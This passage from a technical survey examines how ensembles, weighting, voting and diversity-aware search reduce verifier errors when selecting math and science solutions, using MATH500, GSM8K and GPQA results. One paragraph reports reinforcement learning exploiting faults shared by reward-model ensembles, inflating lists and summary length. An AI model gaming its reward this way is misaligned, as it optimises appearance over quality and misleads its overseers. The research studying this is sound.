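On MATH500, the extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, though the average barely changed. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. Iyengar did not examine the wording of these answers, so we don't know whether they were unusually fluent.

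Extra judging also uses computation that could produce more candidates. When a judge call took as much computation as writing a solution, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best use of the same computation on MATH500 and 3.8 points below on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 points below the best on MATH500 and 2.6 below on GPQA. The right number of judge calls therefore has to be found by testing on similar problems.

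### What makes verifiers fail differently

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine reward models to limit over-optimization: averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree. Averaging gives little protection if one model greatly overrates a step. Suppose three verifiers give the wrong step "the two changes cancel" scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.35, and give the correct step "50 × 1.2 = 60" scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The average favours the wrong step by 0.70 to 0.55, while the lowest score favours the correct one by 0.50 to 0.35.

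If the lowest of the verifiers' scores is used, a single low score can prevent a wrong step from being accepted, but it can also cause a correct step to be pruned. For example, if one verifier scores terse text too low and gives the correct step 0.30, the wrong step ranks higher again.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated how to make the errors of reward models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five copies five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

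These differences improved selection. When the largest reward models were used to choose among summaries, those chosen by ensembles whose members differed in pretraining beat the generator's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors.

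Averaging the ensemble removed errors peculiar to one member, but reinforcement learning still exploited faults that all the members shared. Training a chat assistant against an ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists to about half, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and dropped numbers. The fluency hypothesis concerns surface features like these, although the reward models scored chat and summaries, not reasoning.

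Pretraining several models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a single shared model with several output layers, and takes the lowest of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save compute, such as giving each member a small set of extra parameters or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that members sharing a pretrained base are less diverse, so these methods probably weaken the protection against shared faults.

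Combining verifiers with opposite biases might be a more promising way to remove a style bias, but none of these ensemble studies tried it. Fein and colleagues found that DeBERTa rewarded padding while four newer reward models penalised it, so a suitable average of their scores could cancel part of the effect.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

Verifiers also differ in quality, and a simple average ignores this. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, collected 33 reward models and judges whose success rates at choosing answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights learned from correct labels beat a simple average by up to 11.2 points. They designed their system, Weaver, to find good weights with very few labels.

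Weaver turns each score into a vote to accept or reject, discards verifiers that seem unreliable, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Let *p* be the share of responses that are correct, which Weaver estimates from labels on 1% of the questions. If verifier *i* accepts a share *t*<sub>i</sub> of right responses and *f*<sub>i</sub> of wrong ones, then verifiers *i* and *j* should both accept a response with probability

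*p* *t*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *p*) *f*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub>

Weaver fits *t* and *f* to the observed votes of all the verifiers and pairs, then uses those values to calculate the probability that each response is correct.

The formula assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. Suppose half the responses are correct, and three verifiers each accept 90% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones. With independent errors, any two would both accept 16% of the wrong responses. If shared weaknesses raise that to 26%, the equations give estimated acceptance rates of 99% for right responses and 31% for wrong ones, instead of 90% and 40%. The method counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy, so it overrates the three verifiers.

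Weaver still did very well in the main trial, in which Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 responses to each question. The averages also include two sets of exam questions that are not shown.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
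| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The table overstates the benefit of weighting, because Weaver could use judges and other reward models besides the ten in the simple average. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Adding verifiers also helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

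The result on science questions may not carry over to other settings. Iyengar took the combined scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released and submitted the highest-scoring candidate for each problem. This got 86% to 93% of MATH500 problems right, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it got only about 43%, while a single judge call got 46% to 49%. The GPQA test used 646 questions, with answers from an earlier Llama model, so it does not directly contradict the original result, but it suggests rechecking an ensemble whenever the questions or the generator change.

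Running all the verifiers took about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations) per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict their combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and, by their estimate, cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. Such a model will also learn any errors the verifiers share.

### Steadier scores during a tree search

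Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, used an ensemble inside the search. They found that a verifier's scores for ten correct solutions to the same problem could vary widely, especially on hard problems. They attribute this partly to style and phrasing, but the measurement doesn't isolate wording, because correct solutions can also differ in method and detail. Unstable scores make a search jump between paths and leave many unfinished.

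The FETCH system merges steps that mean the same thing, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". A small language model converts each step into a vector, and the search groups steps whose vectors are close. Each group takes the highest score of its members. If the generator writes both "50 × 1.2 = 60" and a smoother version of the same step, the terse one can get the smoother one's score. Fluent versions of a wrong step also raise its group's score, so merging reduces the penalty for terse wording but doesn't help the verifier find mistakes.

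FETCH also changes the verifier's training targets, mixing the outcome of a sampled continuation with the verifier's own scores for later steps. With three steps left and the setting used for GSM8K, the outcome gets a weight of 0.64 and the next two scores get 0.20 and 0.16. If the verifier scores both of those steps 0.90, the target is 0.96 for a solution that succeeds and 0.32 for one that fails, instead of 1 and 0. Mixing in the scores reduces noise, but if the verifier is wrong about those later steps, the new target keeps part of the error.

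FETCH averages the scores of two verifiers during the search. The table shows the full system with three of the four search methods that Wang and colleagues tested. On MATH500, they used merging and averaging but left out the new training targets.

| Search | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens per problem | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first | 82.4% → 85.2% | 2,470 → 870 | 38.2% → 38.4% | 6,510 → 3,040 |
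| Beam | 82.8% → 84.2% | 1,550 → 1,190 | 37.8% → 39.6% | 6,500 → 7,040 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% → 85.3% | 10,700 → 2,600 | 37.4% → 40.0% | 59,000 → 22,900 |

The savings in tokens are much clearer than the gains in accuracy, particularly on MATH500, where one percentage point is five problems. Merging produced most of the savings. With merging alone, best-first search scored 83.6% on GSM8K. Adding the new targets raised this to 84.3%, averaging two verifiers instead raised it to 84.8%, and doing both raised it to 85.2%. The token counts don't include the compute used to run the second verifier.

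FETCH mainly addresses random variation in scores, which can cause false pruning, where a search abandons a good path too soon. If both verifiers score the same fluent mistake above correct reasoning, the mistake will also have the higher average score.

### Adding up scores by answer

A system can also keep its verifier but give each score less influence. In score-weighted voting, the system adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Suppose three terse solutions to the price problem reach 48 euros and score 0.55 each, while one fluent but wrong solution reaches 50 and scores 0.90. Best-of-N submits 50, but weighted voting submits 48, which has a total of 1.65 against 0.90. If three fluent solutions make the same mistake and score 0.90 each, 50 wins by 2.70 to 1.65.

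Score-weighted voting protects against a wrong answer that gets a very high score, whether from noise or from a bias towards fluent text, but only if that answer is rare. Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong answers did tend to be rare, which favours weighted voting. Even so, the gains are inconsistent. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, switching from best-of-N to weighted voting raised accuracy from 35.2% to 37.2% on MATH500 but lowered it from 63.4% to 62.0% on GSM-Plus.

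Li and colleagues built this kind of voting into a search method called CRISP, which works in rounds:

1. The generator writes several complete solutions.
2. The system groups them by final answer and adds up the scores in each group.
3. If all the solutions agree, it stops and submits that answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the opening steps of high-scoring solutions from the leading groups, and the generator continues from those in the next round.

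Writing complete solutions avoids pruning at every step. Stopping when the solutions agree saves computation, but it can't correct a verifier's choice in that round, since there is only one answer to choose. These are the results on MATH500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, PRM | Qwen2.5-3B, outcome model | Llama3.1-8B, PRM | Llama3.1-8B, outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 64% | 64% | 57% | 57% |
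| Best-of-N | 61% | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| Score-weighted vote | 60% | 67% | 62% | 53% |
| CRISP | 76% | 70% | 67% | 49% |

CRISP was the best of these methods in three of the four pairings. With Llama and the outcome reward model, it did worse than ignoring the verifier. This is probably because CRISP also uses the scores to choose openings, so a poor verifier affects both what the generator writes next and the final vote. If a leading group starts from "the two changes cancel", later rounds can reuse that opening and add votes for the answer of 50 euros.

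On MATH500, CRISP generated about as much text as best-of-N and less than half as much as beam search. It took 91 seconds, compared with 59 for best-of-N and 269 for beam search.

### Keeping paths that the verifier ranks low

Voting on final answers cannot recover a correct path that the search has dropped. Yu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce such losses in a beam search that used a value model to keep eight of 64 candidates at each step.

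Their simpler method picks the survivors at random, with higher-scoring paths more likely to survive. Raising a setting called temperature makes the scores matter less. In the price example, where the wrong step scores 0.80 and the correct one 0.55, a search that keeps one path this way would keep the correct step 8% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 44% at 1 and 49% at 10.

Random selection raised the share of selection steps that kept at least one valid path. At a temperature of 10, the gain was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH500 and 11.2 on the hardest MATH problems when training had excluded that level. At this temperature, a path with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. On hard problems, an almost random choice kept a valid path more often than taking the verifier's top eight did, perhaps because the top eight often shared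 the same mistake and a random eight would be more varied.

Random selection reduces false pruning from both noise and bias, because the search relies less on the scores. But it also keeps more bad paths. Keeping one valid path won't change the result if the verifier still prefers the fluent wrong solution at the end, and Yu and colleagues did not report whether random selection improved final accuracy.

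Their other method has the generator finish each partial path once, then mixes the verifier's score for the finished solution with its score for the partial path. It worked best when the search used only the score for the finished solution, with gains of 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH500. An equal mix of the two scores lowered the MATH500 result by 0.8 points. In the price example, looking ahead would help if the verifier gave the finished correct solution 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90, but not if it still scored the wrong one higher when both were complete. Looking ahead also requires 64 extra completions at every step.

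### Penalising similar paths

Joo and Klabjan address the possibility that a beam fills up with versions of one overrated mistake. They assume that a PRM makes similar errors on similar paths, and measure similarity from the PRM's internal representations. The search then keeps the set of paths with the highest value of

total score − *B*√(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>)

Here *K*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between paths *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1, and the sum includes each path's similarity of 1 with itself. The constant *B* sets how large the PRM's errors could be. If the assumption about similar errors holds, the PRM could have overrated the whole set by at most the second term.

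Suppose a beam holds two paths and *B* is 0.5. Two nearly identical versions of "the two changes cancel" score 0.80 each, for a total of 1.60. Their similarities sum to 4, so the penalty is 0.5 × √4 = 1.00 and the set is worth 0.60. Replacing one of them with the unrelated step "50 × 1.2 = 60" lowers the total score to 1.35, but the similarities now sum to 2, so the penalty falls to 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 and the set is worth 0.64. The search therefore keeps the short correct step despite its lower score. With *B* at 0.3, it would keep the two wrong ones.

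Joo and Klabjan set *B* automatically from how much the PRM's scores vary within a path. They tested two small generators with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and their method was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. On MATH500, with up to 64 parallel paths and a Qwen generator, it reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for ordinary PRM-guided beam search and 76.8% for best-of-64. With Phi-3.5-mini, it reached 70.2%, compared with 66.4% for beam search and 65.8% for best-of-64.

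The reported average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search are relative. On AIME, for example, an increase from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an improvement of almost 90%, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. Across GSM8K and MATH500, the average gain was about 1.9 percentage points. The method needs no further training and added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 paths.

The penalty targets errors that similar paths share. It can keep a terse correct path from losing its place in the beam to several copies of a fluent wrong one. But if the PRM overrates fluent text in general, wrong paths with quite different content can all benefit, and the penalty will treat them as diverse. The PRM's scores also still affect the choice of final answer, and a diverse beam can't correct those scores if they favor the wrong solution.
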